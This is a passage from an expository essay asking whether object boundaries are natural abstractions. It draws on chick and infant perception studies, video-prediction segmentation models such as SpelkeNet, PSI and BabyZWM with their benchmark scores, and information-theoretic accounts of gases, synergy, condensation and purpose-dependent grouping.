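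The triangle results also differ from those for infants, who didn't connect the parts of Kellman and Spelke's motionless triangle. One explanation is that chicks use shape as well as motion. Another is that a chick can create relative motion between the triangle and its cover by walking around its cage, which an infant strapped into a seat can't do.

In a 2013 study, Justin Wood controlled the chicks' experience even more strictly. He raised them in chambers where the only object they saw in their first week was a virtual one on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, they could recognise it from angles they had never seen. This shows that very little experience is enough for such recognition, but the object appeared alone, so the chicks didn't have to separate it from anything. In 2021, Wood and Samantha Wood reported that chicks raised with one object against one background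 could also recognise it against new backgrounds, which requires separating the object from its background.

In an experiment the two of them published in 2016, chicks raised with a slowly turning object recognised it from new angles, but chicks raised with a fast one didn't, and the faster the object turned, the less they generalised. If the chicks had hatched with a fully formed ability to recognise objects, the speed shouldn't have mattered so much. The result makes sense if chicks learn to recognise objects by linking views that follow closely on one another, which works only in a world where things change gradually.

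### Units without edges or motion

Adults can learn new object-like units even when nothing moves and no outline marks where one unit ends. In 2019 Gábor Lengyel and colleagues showed people scenes made of abstract shapes. The viewers weren't told that some shapes always appeared together as a pair. Within any one scene, the join between the shapes in a pair looked the same as the join between two pairs, so people could discover the pairs only by comparing many scenes.

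Suppose a simple design of this kind has six pairs of shapes, and each scene shows three of the pairs. Whether one shape is present determines whether its partner is, so the two share 1 bit of information. Two shapes from different pairs share only about 0.03 bits. A viewer who tracks which shapes appear together can therefore recover the pairs, much as one can recover a chair from the information its parts share.

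Lengyel and colleagues then had people judge which combinations of shapes looked familiar and, in a separate test, pull scenes apart by hand. People who had only looked at the shapes pulled scenes apart as if the pairs were physically joined. A second group learned the pairs by pulling scenes apart and later found the same pairs visually familiar. People who did well on one test tended to do well on the other.

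This supports the argument from shared information. People don't need edges or common motion to form a unit, and once they form one, they expect it to hold together physically. But the experimenters chose the pairs arbitrarily, so the units reflect the statistics of the scenes rather than any fact about solid matter. The participants were also adults, who had decades to learn that things that always appear together are often attached. The study shows that they readily apply this expectation, but it can't show where it came from.

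### Shared world or shared ancestors

Humans and chickens could both have inherited a tendency to group things that move together. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and bird brains are organised quite differently from ours, but that ancestor already had eyes and had to get around among solid things. If both species did inherit the tendency, together they would provide little more evidence than either alone that object boundaries exist in the world for any learner to find.

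Even an inherited tendency to group things by common motion partly reflects the world. If evolution favoured animals with this tendency, the likely reason is that things which move together usually are attached. An animal that expected otherwise would wrongly predict what happens when it pulls a branch. In this sense natural selection is also a learner, and it learned from the same world, but it responded to animals' needs as well. Humans and chickens both have to find food, avoid collisions and recognise their parents, and both are between a few centimetres and two metres tall, so their agreement can't show what a learner without those needs would do.

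The 2016 rearing experiment is better evidence for the world's role than agreement between species, because changing the chicks' world changed their abilities. A more direct test would raise chicks in a virtual world where separate things usually move together and connected things often break apart. If the chicks learned to group things by that world's unusual rules, they would be following its statistics, but if they kept grouping by common motion, they would be showing a bias they had hatched with. Neural networks offer another way to distinguish the two explanations, because they have no evolutionary history or biological needs.

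### Poking a photograph

A network that predicts video has no built-in list of objects, so researchers need a way to extract one. *SpelkeNet*, the system described in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025), uses simulated pushes to find Spelke objects, which are bodies of matter that move as a unit when pushed.

SpelkeNet is a Transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 7,000 hours of video. Its training data describe each picture as a set of small patches and add the optical flow, which is an arrow for each patch showing how far it moves before a later frame. The network learns to predict missing arrows from the picture and from any arrows it already has. To find the object at some point in a photograph, Venkatesh and colleagues go through these steps:

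1. They tell the network that the camera is still. Otherwise it could explain any movement by a turn of the camera, and the whole picture would move.
2. They add one arrow at the chosen point, for example 10 pixels to the right. This is the virtual poke.
3. The network fills in the arrows for the rest of the picture. It gives probabilities rather than a single answer, so they can draw several possible futures for each poke.
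4. They repeat this with pokes in other directions, eight in all.
5. They score each place u in the picture by how well its predicted movement follows the pokes, and keep the places whose scores are above an automatically chosen cut-off.

The score is the average

d(u) = (1/R) Σᵣ fᵣ · mᵣ(u),

where R is the number of pokes, fᵣ is the arrow of poke r and mᵣ(u) is the average movement predicted at u after it. The dot stands for the usual product of two arrows, which is large and positive when they point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways.

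Suppose we poke a cup by 10 pixels in eight evenly spaced directions. If the network predicts that the rim always moves with the poked spot, the rim scores 10 × 10 = 100. The table stays still and scores 0. Suppose the network also predicts that a ball will roll 5 pixels to the right whatever happens to the cup. After a poke to the right, the ball scores 50, and we might mistake it for part of the cup. After a poke to the left it scores −50, and its average over all eight directions is 0. Several pokes can therefore separate things that move because of the cup from things that only happen to move at the same time, which a single video of the cup and ball couldn't do.

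To find every object without being given a point, the method first uses the network to predict which places are likely to move. This excludes most floors and walls. The method then pokes many of the likely places and groups the pixels that respond similarly.

*PSI* (Probabilistic Structure Integrator) is a later system from largely the same team. It has 7 billion parameters, and Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained it on 3 million video clips in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*. It can predict the arrows and also draw the picture that would result from a movement. It finds objects with 8 pokes. On the measure explained below, it scored 0.59 with one poke, 0.64 with four and 0.68 with eight. Going from 100 million to 7 billion parameters raised the score from 0.62 to 0.68.

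SpelkeNet and PSI learned without being given outlines of objects, but they did have other help. Both trained on motion arrows from SEA-RAFT, a network that other researchers had trained on examples with known motion. The Internet videos in the training set had also been filtered to favour movement and activity.

### The scores on SpelkeBench

Venkatesh and colleagues made *SpelkeBench*, a set of photographs in which each Spelke object is outlined, to compare such systems. They took most of the pictures from EntitySeg, an existing collection in which people had outlined nearly everything. They removed background regions such as sky and ground, then looked through the rest and removed things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures. They then picked 500 varied pictures and added about 50 of robots at work, which they outlined themselves.

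SpelkeBench therefore measures agreement with one definition of an object. People judged by eye what in the photographs would move if pushed, so a system gets no credit for outlining a wall, even perfectly.

The main measure is the area shared by the system's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area they cover. If a cup covers 100 pixels and a system's outline includes 80 of them plus 20 pixels of table, its score is 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the correct objects that a system finds, averaged over stricter and looser standards for a match. In the first test, each system is given the location of one point on each object.

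| System | How it learned | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet and PSI | Predicting motion in video | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| SAM2 | Outlines checked or drawn by people | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Flow Poke Transformer | Predicting motion after a poke | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Mask2Former | Outlines drawn by people | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| DINOv1 | Comparing views of still pictures | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 (large) | Comparing views of still pictures | 0.25 | 0.49 |
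| CWM | Predicting the pixels of the next frame | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| ProMerge | Grouping DINO features | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| CutLER | Grouping DINO features | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Adaptive Slot Attention | Rebuilding pictures from slots | 0.12 | 0.25 |

SpelkeNet and PSI have the same scores to three decimal places and share a method and training data, so they count as one result. Their lead over SAM2, a widely used system for outlining things in pictures, is modest but statistically reliable. The slot model in the last row does much worse on real photographs than slot models did on simple rendered shapes. This fits the earlier doubt about whether real kitchens meet the conditions of the recovery theorems.

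The systems' ranking is less clear when they have to find all the objects without being given a point. Precision is the share of a system's proposed objects that are correct, and the F1 score combines precision with recall.

| System | Precision | Recall | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet and PSI | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| ProMerge | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CutLER | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
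| SAM2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

SAM2 finds the most objects and outlines them best, but only about one in nine of its proposals matches a Spelke object. The difference in F1 between PSI and ProMerge is not statistically significant.

### Labels, shadows and neighbouring cups

The mistakes are more informative than the averages, because each kind of system tends to divide scenes differently. SAM2 often divides a scene where the texture changes, so it outlines the logo on a bottle, the lens of a camera, a patch of bare skin or a shadow, none of which normally moves separately. Methods based on DINO tend to merge similar neighbours. DINO learns to give matching descriptions to different views of the same picture, and it ends up describing two cups almost identically, so a method that groups similar descriptions may treat two adjacent cups as one. CWM, the forerunner of SpelkeNet, also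 merges things that are close together, because it makes a single prediction of the next frame. When several outcomes are possible, that prediction is a blurred average that spreads over neighbouring objects.

If we poke the bottom item in a stack, SpelkeNet finds a region that includes everything the item supports. This is accurate, since pulling a book also moves the cup on top of it. But if we poke the cup, the book stays where it is, so the object we find depends on where we poke. Moving together isn't symmetrical in the way that belonging to the same object should be. We could fix this by putting two surfaces in one object only if pushing either one moves the other. Irreducibility would also separate the cup from the book, because the cup can move in ways that the book doesn't share. PSI uses the asymmetry by estimating, for each pair of objects, how likely one is to move when the other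 does. It can then take a pile apart by repeatedly removing the item that disturbs the others least.

The systems learned from different kinds of data with different aims and arrived at different groupings, which is some evidence against the strongest form of convergence on natural abstractions. But part of the disagreement may be about which thing a point refers to. A point on a bottle's label is on both the label and the bottle. SAM2 gives several candidate outlines for each point, and its overlap score on SpelkeBench is 0.62 using its most confident outline and 0.50 using its least confident. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of how well video models follow physics, gave SAM2 prompts designed for the task and found an overlap of 0.94 with hand-drawn outlines in its own scenes. Those scenes differ from SpelkeBench's photographs, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that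 SAM2 can find an object's edges well enough once it is clear which object is meant.

A second benchmark, 3DEditBench, depends less on anyone's opinion of what would move, because each of its 100 real scenes comes with a photograph of the correct result after one object moves. A picture-editing program has to produce that result from a point on the object and a description of the movement, and it needs an outline to know which pixels to move. Venkatesh and colleagues ran four editing programs with outlines from SpelkeNet and from SAM. All four placed the object more accurately with SpelkeNet's outlines. In the best program, the object's overlap with its correct position was 0.78 with SpelkeNet's outlines and 0.63 with SAM's. So SpelkeNet's groupings correspond better than SAM's to what moves in the world. However, the benchmark only tests moving objects, and a system that had to read a bottle's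 label would be right to outline the label separately.

### Video from children's heads

SpelkeNet learned from far more varied video than any infant sees. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model, BabyZWM, on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The model receives all of one frame and 10 percent of the patches in a second, and predicts the rest of the second frame. It never receives motion arrows from another network. To find an object, the researchers move one patch to a new position in the second frame, keep the corners of the picture fixed to show that the camera is still, and look at what else moves in the prediction.

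BabyZWM's overlap score on SpelkeBench is 0.50, about the same as the best version of Mask2Former, which learned from outlines people drew. The same network trained on 7,000 hours of more varied video reached 0.61. In tests with a hand and one or two objects on a table, BabyZWM was right nearly every time about whether an object moves as a whole, whether a push passes from one object to another, and whether an untouched object stays still. These are close to Spelke's principles of cohesion and contact, and the network learned them from home videos. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

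Aw and colleagues also varied the training while keeping the videos and the network's design the same. This is a fairly direct test of whether different learners in the same world find the same objects:

| What the network sees during training | Overlap when poked | Overlap when grouping similar patches |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10 percent of the second | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 percent of each frame | 0.48 | 0.38 |
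| 55 percent of each frame | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The first two networks find objects almost equally well, and the third largely fails. This is probably because a network that is given more than half of every frame can fill most gaps from the surrounding patches, with little need to track what moved where. The videos showed the same world to all three networks, so a learner seems to find objects when its task forces it to follow motion. The result doesn't show that every learner will find them.

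A network can also pick out objects without learning from motion. Aw and colleagues also tested DINOv3, a newer network that learns from still pictures, by grouping patches with similar descriptions. This method needs a threshold for how similar two patches must be to count as the same object, which plays the same role as the tolerance that decided where the chair ended. With larger input pictures than BabyZWM had, DINOv3 scored 0.57 at the best threshold and about 0.16 at much stricter or looser ones. The researchers chose the threshold by trying each one on SpelkeBench itself, so 0.57 is the most the method could achieve rather than what it would achieve without that tuning.

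Aw and colleagues take a middle position in the debate over what infants are born with. In their view, the general design, the way of learning and the procedures for getting answers out are innate, and everything about particular scenes is learned. They see their results as evidence against the view that infants need a large stock of innate ideas about objects. BabyZWM does show that a learner can pick up how things move from a child's view of a few rooms. But the researchers built a rule into the procedure for finding objects, that an object is whatever moves along with a poked patch, which is essentially Spelke's principle of cohesion. The same network scores lower when they group similar patches instead.

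## A dog, a machine and a cooling gas: things that are not rigid

A method that identifies objects by poking a patch and seeing what moves with it works poorly on air or water, because their parts drift apart within seconds. A dog is an intermediate case, since its head and tail move together only roughly. If the argument from shared information worked only for rigid bodies, it would cover a small fraction of the things people have words for.

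### Summaries of a gas

A gas in a cylinder with a piston is a standard example of a natural latent for Wentworth and Lorell. Someone can compress the gas, heat it or let some out, but once it has settled, every chunk of it has the same temperature T, pressure P and density n (the number of molecules per unit of volume). Redundancy holds because one can measure all three quantities in any chunk. Mediation holds because someone who knows them learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining a distant chunk, unless they can trace every molecule back through its collisions. Any two of the quantities determine the third through the ideal gas law, P = nkT, where k is a constant.

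The chunks have to be large enough for the speeds of their molecules to give the temperature precisely. At room temperature and pressure, a cubic millimetre of gas contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their speeds give the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. A cube a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, with about 24,000 molecules, gives it to within 1.6 degrees, and a single molecule only to within about 250 degrees. The chunks also have to be far apart, because neighbouring molecules collide and share information that the temperature doesn't explain. Wentworth expects that most ways of choosing well-separated chunks lead to the same latent.

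Half of the gas also passes these tests, just as half a chair did. If we take the largest set of chunks that share the latent, the gas extends to the walls of the cylinder, which seems right, but the result depends on which quantity we use. Wentworth describes two cylinders of gas that push against each other through a piston. They settle at the same pressure but can have different temperatures and densities, so they are one system only with respect to pressure. Sharing a temperature isn't enough to make two things one object either, since a chair that has stood in a room all day has the same temperature as the air, but nobody considers it part of the air.

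### When the gas freezes

If we cool the gas until it is solid, we can tell from any piece of the lump how the rest is positioned and oriented, and the lump keeps its shape over time. Wentworth says that temperature and pressure are then presumably no longer a natural latent. We can still measure the temperature from any piece, so mediation is the condition that fails. Even if we know the lump's temperature, we can still learn where one end is by looking at the other.

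Wentworth proposes that a phase change in general is a change in which variables are natural latents, not just in their values. His other example is the Ising model, a large grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When the grid is hot, this tendency is weak and distant magnets are independent, so the natural latent is empty. When it is cold enough, most of the magnets settle on one direction. Distant chunks are then independent given that direction, which can be read from any large chunk.

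Suppose each magnet in the cold grid points the consensus way 90 percent of the time. The consensus direction starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Looking at one magnet reduces this to 0.47 bits, and looking at nine magnets that are far apart reduces it to about 0.005 bits. In the hot grid, one direction may still be slightly more common overall, but a small chunk gives almost no information about which one it is, and knowing the direction explains almost nothing about the chunks.

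Physicists call a quantity like the consensus direction an order parameter, and neural networks can find some order parameters without being told what to look for. According to a review, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), networks trained to compress snapshots of Ising grids learn latents close to the magnetisation, the average direction of the magnets. Özönder (2025), in *Attention to Order*, reports a single strong pattern of correlation in the ordered phase and no strong one in the disordered phase.

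Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*, used a criterion close to Wentworth's idea of information at a distance. They trained a network to summarise a block of a simulated material in a way that keeps as much information as possible about everything beyond a buffer zone around the block. From these summaries they obtained order parameters and a map of the phases. These results are good evidence that the latents exist and that different methods can find them, though in each case people had already chosen the grid and its variables.

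The proposed definition of phase change has some trouble with boiling. Temperature, pressure and density summarise both a liquid and its vapour, so boiling seems to change only their values, with a sudden drop in density. Wentworth could reply that we have to calculate temperature differently for a chunk of liquid than for a chunk of vapour. The definition may also be too broad. If we press two cylinders of gas together so that heat can pass between them, their temperature becomes a shared latent, but neither gas has changed phase.

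The proposal describes the phases better than the transition between them. Near the temperature at which an Ising grid becomes ordered, the grid has large regions of spins pointing in each direction, with smaller islands of the opposite direction inside them and still smaller islands inside those. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) suggests such grids as a test for theories of abstraction, because two learners could summarise them with different sets of averages, neither obviously better.

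### One atom of a dog

A reader of Wentworth's examples objected that they leave out most of the interesting cases. No atom in a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, because the same atom in the same state could be in a cat or an elephant. A precisely engineered machine may be a harder case, since the position of one arm might be compatible with both digging and travelling. The information is in the combination of parts. Information theorists use the term synergy when several parts together give information that no smaller selection of them gives.

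The simplest example is the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Imagine a machine with two arms that each point up or down, independently and with equal probability. It travels when the arms match and digs when they differ.

| Left arm | Right arm | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | travel |
| up | down | dig |
| down | up | dig |
| down | down | travel |

Each column has an entropy of 1 bit, but all three together have only 2 bits, because any two columns determine the third. Someone who sees just the left arm is still uncertain about the mode by a full bit, since one of the two remaining rows is "travel" and the other is "dig". The right arm alone is just as uninformative, but both arms together settle the question:

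I(left; mode) = I(right; mode) = 0, and I(left, right; mode) = 1.

The mode therefore fails redundancy completely, and it also fails mediation. The arms share no information on their own, but someone who knows the mode can work out either arm from the other, so I(left; right | mode) = 1. The only natural latent over the two arms is a constant, so it omits the mode, which is what an operator would most want to know.

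This objection applies more to identifying what a thing is than to finding where it ends. Someone who can't read DNA can learn little about a moving dog's species from a tuft of its fur, but can tell from the tuft where the rest of the dog is to within about a metre. An argument about boundaries depends mainly on this information about location.

### Larger chunks, random samples and repeated looks

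One reply is to use larger parts, as with the gas. Any piece of tissue with a few intact cells contains the dog's DNA, which identifies the species. But the best kind of piece varies. A reader can work out a book's topic much more easily from a short passage than from the same number of letters scattered through the book. For the machine, someone may learn nothing about the mode from a large chunk of one arm, but could learn it from a few atoms in different places. So somebody has to decide which parts count as close together and how many to take.

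It doesn't help much to use the weak redundancy condition, which allows any one part to be missing and which dots of paint on the chair could meet. Suppose we add a third part, a lamp that lights up while the machine digs. Under the strong condition, the three parts have no natural latent, because no two of them share information but any two determine the third. Under the weak condition they do have one, but it is the complete 2-bit description of the machine, so it summarises nothing. Wentworth thinks the weak condition is wrong for dogs too, since one can remove far more than one atom and still recognise a dog. He and Lorell had already moved to the strong condition in *Calculating natural latents via resampling*.

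He would prefer something in between. If most random samples of 2 percent of the atoms are enough to recognise a dog, then the atoms should be nearly independent, in some suitable sense, given that it is a dog. But he explained that the obvious version fails because "we can use xor tricks" to spread information over many variables, so that it can be recovered from any 2 percent of them but not even partly from fewer. His construction needs variables with exponentially large entropy, so he hoped that limiting the size of each part would make the idea work.

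A limit on size is probably not enough, because a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting secrets does the same with small parts. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a line starts, and the line's slope is random. With the right kind of arithmetic, one point on the line reveals nothing about the starting height, and two points determine it. If we use a curve that takes 20 points to determine, and do the arithmetic with remainders after division by 1,009, we can make 1,000 shares (points on the curve) of about 10 bits each. Any 20 shares reveal the secret, and any 19 reveal nothing about it. But someone who knows the secret can calculate all the other shares from any 19, so the shares are far from independent given the secret. Bodies don't encrypt their species in this way, but a theorem about dogs would need an assumption that excludes such codes.

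Another reply treats successive moments as the parts. Suppose the two-armed machine stays in one mode for an hour, while its arms keep changing at random between the two positions that the mode allows. The states of the whole machine at one o'clock and at half past one share exactly 1 bit, the mode. Either state is enough to determine the mode, so the mode is an exact natural latent. The reader who raised the objection considered this reply and found it unambitious, but it fully handles the XOR example. It assumes that the learner already treats the two arms as one machine, so it can't explain how the learner works out where the machine ends.

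### Building up level by level

The last reply is that abstractions come in levels. Atoms together determine what a molecule is, molecules together determine what a tissue or an organ is, and each of several organs reveals the species on its own. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) turns this into a procedure. For every subset of the variables, the procedure computes the information that only the whole subset reveals and adds it to the list of variables as a new one. It then looks for information that several variables on the longer list share, and stores it once.

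For a dog, the new variables include the shape of the skull, the bark and a stretch of DNA, each of which depends on many atoms. Any one of them identifies a dog, but only if we already know that the thing is an ordinary animal, since a statue could also have a dog's head. So "dog" is redundant across these features among animals, but depends on a combination of features among things in general.

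The post also lists problems with the procedure. The procedure describes the two arms with 3 bits, one for each arm and one for the mode, when 2 bits are enough. The number of subsets also doubles with every variable, reaching about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. A commenter suggested a simpler definition, in which one picks a collection of subsets and requires each to reveal the latent. That allows for skulls and barks, but the difficulty is then in choosing the subsets.

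### What the weaker conditions guarantee

The most developed work on weaker redundancy is condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to organise information into concepts. It uses many latents instead of one, and labels each with the observations it is about. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If we store each word separately, at 2 bits a word, answering a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits. The two words contain only 3 bits between them, because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, with a label for all three words, reduces the number of bits we have to read to 3. A condensation is good if answering any such question requires reading few more bits than the relevant words together contain.

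A perfect condensation must satisfy the strong form of redundancy, because each observation under a label must be enough to reveal the latent. The machine with two arms and a lamp has no perfect condensation. If the three bits are stored separately, questions about one or two parts use as few bits as possible, but a question about all three uses 3 bits when 2 would be enough.

In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) prove that a nearly perfect condensation provides a weak natural latent for any group of observations. It provides a strong one if almost all the information that any of those observations share is common to the whole group. A dog doesn't meet this requirement, because the bones of one leg share information with one another that the skull doesn't have.

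Eisenstat has since proposed a condition closer to Wentworth's idea of sampling. A latent need only be recoverable from sets that include more than a certain number of the observations it is about. In his example, each observation is the total of two rolls, one from each of two biased dice, and every die contributes to many observations. One total gives little information about either die, but enough totals reveal the bias of each. If two learners' latents meet this condition, along with a suitable independence condition and a limit on their number, the two sets of latents will be closely related. They match one to one if the latents are about sufficiently different sets of observations. Otherwise, a few of one learner's latents are enough to determine each of the other's. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without a full statement or proof.

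*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that if the costs of answering questions are near their minimum, the latents meet both the recovery and the independence conditions. The converse holds only with a stronger recovery condition.

So learners can agree on a latent even if some parts don't reveal it, which answers much of the synergy objection. But scenes full of objects may not meet even the weaker conditions. Twenty measured points reveal less about a tree's shape when they are bunched together than when they are scattered, so counting points isn't enough. Eisenstat suggests requiring the points to be spread out, but doubts that the colours in a visual scene would meet even that condition. Large branches are also a problem, because one needs to see a large branch to know the tree's shape, which makes the latents for the branch and the tree hard to separate. There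 is also no direct test on trained networks yet. Kirchner used the cost measure to compare ways of extracting concepts from language models, but did not test whether two good sets of concepts agree.

### A lamp, a towel, a heap, a river and a flame

A desk lamp with a base, two arms and a head consists of four rigid pieces and three hinges. Four loose pieces would need 24 numbers for their positions and orientations, but the lamp needs only nine: six for the base and one for each hinge. Each piece has its own natural latent, but the lamp as a whole has none at a single moment, because the angle of the lowest hinge can't be worked out from the head alone. Over time, though, neighbouring pieces always meet at the same hinge, and a learner who watches for long enough can use this to find the edge of the lamp as well as the edges of its pieces. Much of a dog's skeleton works the same way.

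A towel has no rigid pieces. Describing the folds of a 1 m by 0.5 m towel down to about 20 mm takes the positions of some 1,250 points, or 3,750 numbers. At any one moment the towel has only overlapping patches, none of them best, like the bicycle chain. The lasting summary is the set of distances measured along the cloth. Points 200 mm apart along the towel are never much more than 200 mm apart in the air, however someone crumples it. This gives the towel a definite boundary, although a learner may have to see someone pull the towel off a pile of similar ones to find that boundary.

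The grains in a heap of dry sand are rigid objects, and the question is whether the heap is an object too. Poured sand forms a cone with a slope of roughly 34 degrees, so three numbers describe the heap, two for the position of the top and one for its height. A small patch of the slope shows which way is uphill, but not how far away the top is. Two patches on different sides are enough to locate the top, because their uphill directions cross there. The heap therefore has a good summary that can be recovered from pairs of patches, which the weaker conditions allow. The summary marks the heap's boundary poorly, because including or excluding a few dozen loose grains at the foot doesn't change the three numbers.

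A river stays in place while its water flows away. Water moving at 1 m/s travels 86 km in a day, so a learner that groups specks by following them would track the water downstream rather than identify the river. The rate of flow is the summary that separate stretches share. A stretch 20 m wide and 2 m deep, moving at 1 m/s, carries 40 cubic metres a second. If the river narrows to 10 m at the same depth, the water speeds up to 2 m/s and the flow is still 40 cubic metres a second. The river has a clear boundary at its banks but not at its ends. If a tributary adds 10 cubic metres a second, the stretches above and below the junction have different latents, though people usually call both by the same name.

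*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* discusses the opposite case, a pattern that moves while its material stays in place. Its example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The glider repeatedly returns to the same shape as it moves diagonally across the grid. A level-by-level procedure that starts from a fixed list of cells has trouble with the glider because its cells keep changing.

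The gas and the reactions in a candle flame are constantly replaced. Gas rising at about 1 m/s passes through a flame 30 mm high in 0.03 seconds, though the flame can last for hours. The position of the wick and the rate at which the wax burns largely determine where the flame will be and how tall it will be a minute later, so they are a fair natural latent between one minute and the next. They don't determine how much of the gas counts as flame. The yellow glow fades out over a few millimetres, but the gas 100 mm above it is still hot enough to burn a hand.

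## A stack of chairs: dependence on purpose and level of detail

Whether someone wants to read by a candle or keep a hand clear of it may affect how much of the hot gas above it counts as flame. Purpose also matters for solid things, such as the stack of chairs that Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) describe in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. Someone moving the stack does best to treat it as one object. Someone counting the chairs has to treat each chair as an object, and someone repairing a chair may need to divide it further. Greff et al. conclude that no single division into objects suits every situation, so a learner has to fit its division to the task.

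Purpose might only select from a short list of groupings already present in the world, or it might create the groupings, so that a new purpose can call for boundaries that nothing in the scene marks. Defenders of natural abstractions can accept the first view, since the stack, the chair and the leg could all be natural abstractions, so opponents need the second, stronger claim. To tell the two views apart, we can ask how much more information a learner that already knows the scene well needs to find the boundary someone has in mind. Picking one of eight groupings takes 3 bits, while specifying an arbitrary boundary takes far more.

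### Objects end where prediction fails

Greff and colleagues define objects by their use as building blocks. An object should be modular, meaning that a learner can describe it without its surroundings and reuse the description elsewhere. Their example is three balloons in front of a forest. A unit made of a balloon and the trees behind it would be little use in other scenes. A viewer who sees part of a balloon can fill in the rest, but can't infer from the trees that a fully hidden balloon is there. Prediction works up to the balloon's edge and then fails, and they suggest dividing scenes at such "borders of predictability".

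On this account, pieces of one object should predict each other well, and separate objects should predict each other poorly. These requirements can conflict, so Greff and colleagues expect a Pareto front of good divisions, where improving a division on one requirement makes it worse on the other.

We can calculate the front for a stack of four chairs by extending the example of the block on a rail. Suppose the stack's position along a wall varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 100 mm. Each chair also sits about 5 mm out of line with the stack, and each piece of a chair jitters by 1 mm. Two pieces of the same chair share 6.1 bits of information, and pieces of different chairs share 3.8 bits. No piece shares any information with a broom left elsewhere along the wall.

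| Division of the stack | Least that two pieces of one object share (bits) | Most that pieces of separate objects share (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One stack | 3.8 | 0 |
| Two pairs of chairs | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Four chairs | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Eight half-chairs | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Front half of each chair with the back half of the next | 3.8 | 6.1 |

A good division has a high number in the middle column and a low one on the right. There are 4,140 ways to sort the eight half-chairs into groups, and only the whole stack and the four chairs are on the Pareto front. Any division that cuts through a chair is worse than the four chairs, because it leaves 6.1 bits shared between separate objects. Joining some but not all of the chairs is worse than treating the whole stack as one object. The mover and the counter are choosing between two options, so specifying the choice takes 1 bit. By ignoring the separate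 chairs, the mover loses about 5 mm of accuracy, which hardly matters when getting the stack through a doorway.

The leg that the repairer needs isn't on this front, because a leg in a sound joint shares as much information with the seat as two pieces of the leg share with each other. The repairer cares about the leg because it could come off. But the chair's builder decided where the joint would be, and a second repairer would find it in the same place. The repairer is still selecting, but from a longer list that includes the ways the chair could come apart.

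The front is short because of the gap between 3.8 and 6.1 bits. A heap of brushwood may have no such gap, since twigs shift a little against their branches, small branches shift more against large ones, and so on up to the whole heap. The front could then contain a slightly different division for each degree of looseness, which would make it long.

### Lines, sentences and rows of tiles

Good divisions usually nest, as windows fit into a wall and walls into a house. Greff and colleagues mention a page of text as an exception, because its lines and sentences cut across each other. They expect such cases to be rare. When two divisions cut across each other, some objects must straddle a border where predictability drops, so those objects hold together less well.

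This seems right if only one kind of information matters. But the letters in a line share a height on the page, while the letters in a sentence share a subject and a grammar. If a typesetter narrows the column, the sentences stay the same but the lines break in new places. The typesetter needs lines and the reader needs sentences, and both have real borders. Similarly, the two cylinders of gas were one system with respect to pressure but not temperature. So the menu doesn't have to be a single hierarchy.

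People can switch between such groupings but apparently can't hold two incompatible ones at once. A viewer can see a tiled floor as rows or as columns, for example, but not both at the same moment. Greff and colleagues compare this to a system with several stable states, like a marble that can rest in any of several hollows until a push moves it to another. The push could come from the task, the surroundings or the memory of a grouping that worked before. They think machines should work this way too. A page has more than 3,000 letters, so a learner that represented every possible object at once would have more objects than it could handle, most of them useless to it.

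As the purpose changes, perception jumps between a few groupings. This fits better with purpose selecting among existing groupings than with purpose creating them, in which case one might expect perception to shift gradually. However, some groupings may stand out because of the viewer. Floor tiles line up in rows and columns, but they also line up along the moves of a chess knight, and nobody sees a floor that way. The preference for short, straight lines could come from the human visual system.

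### Three outlines for one click

Programs that outline whatever a user clicks on face the same ambiguity. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, point out that a click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. They call finding an object from one click ill-posed, because it has several right answers and most test collections list only one. A program that gives a single outline tends to average the possible answers. Their program, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), therefore returns three outlines for each click, with an estimate of how good each one is. During training, they compared all three with the correct outline and adjusted the program only for the closest, so that the other two could represent other answers. They found that three were enough for most cases, because nested objects seldom go deeper than a whole, a part and a part of that part.

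Mintun and colleagues tested SAM with single clicks on 23 collections of images. SAM produced three outlines for each click. The outline it rated highest beat the strongest earlier program on 16 of the collections. When they instead used the outline closest to the one listed as correct, SAM did better on all 23. Many of SAM's apparent errors were therefore good outlines of something other than the listed object. People who rated the outlines from 1 to 10 gave averages between 7 and 9, even for collections where SAM had scored worse than the earlier program.

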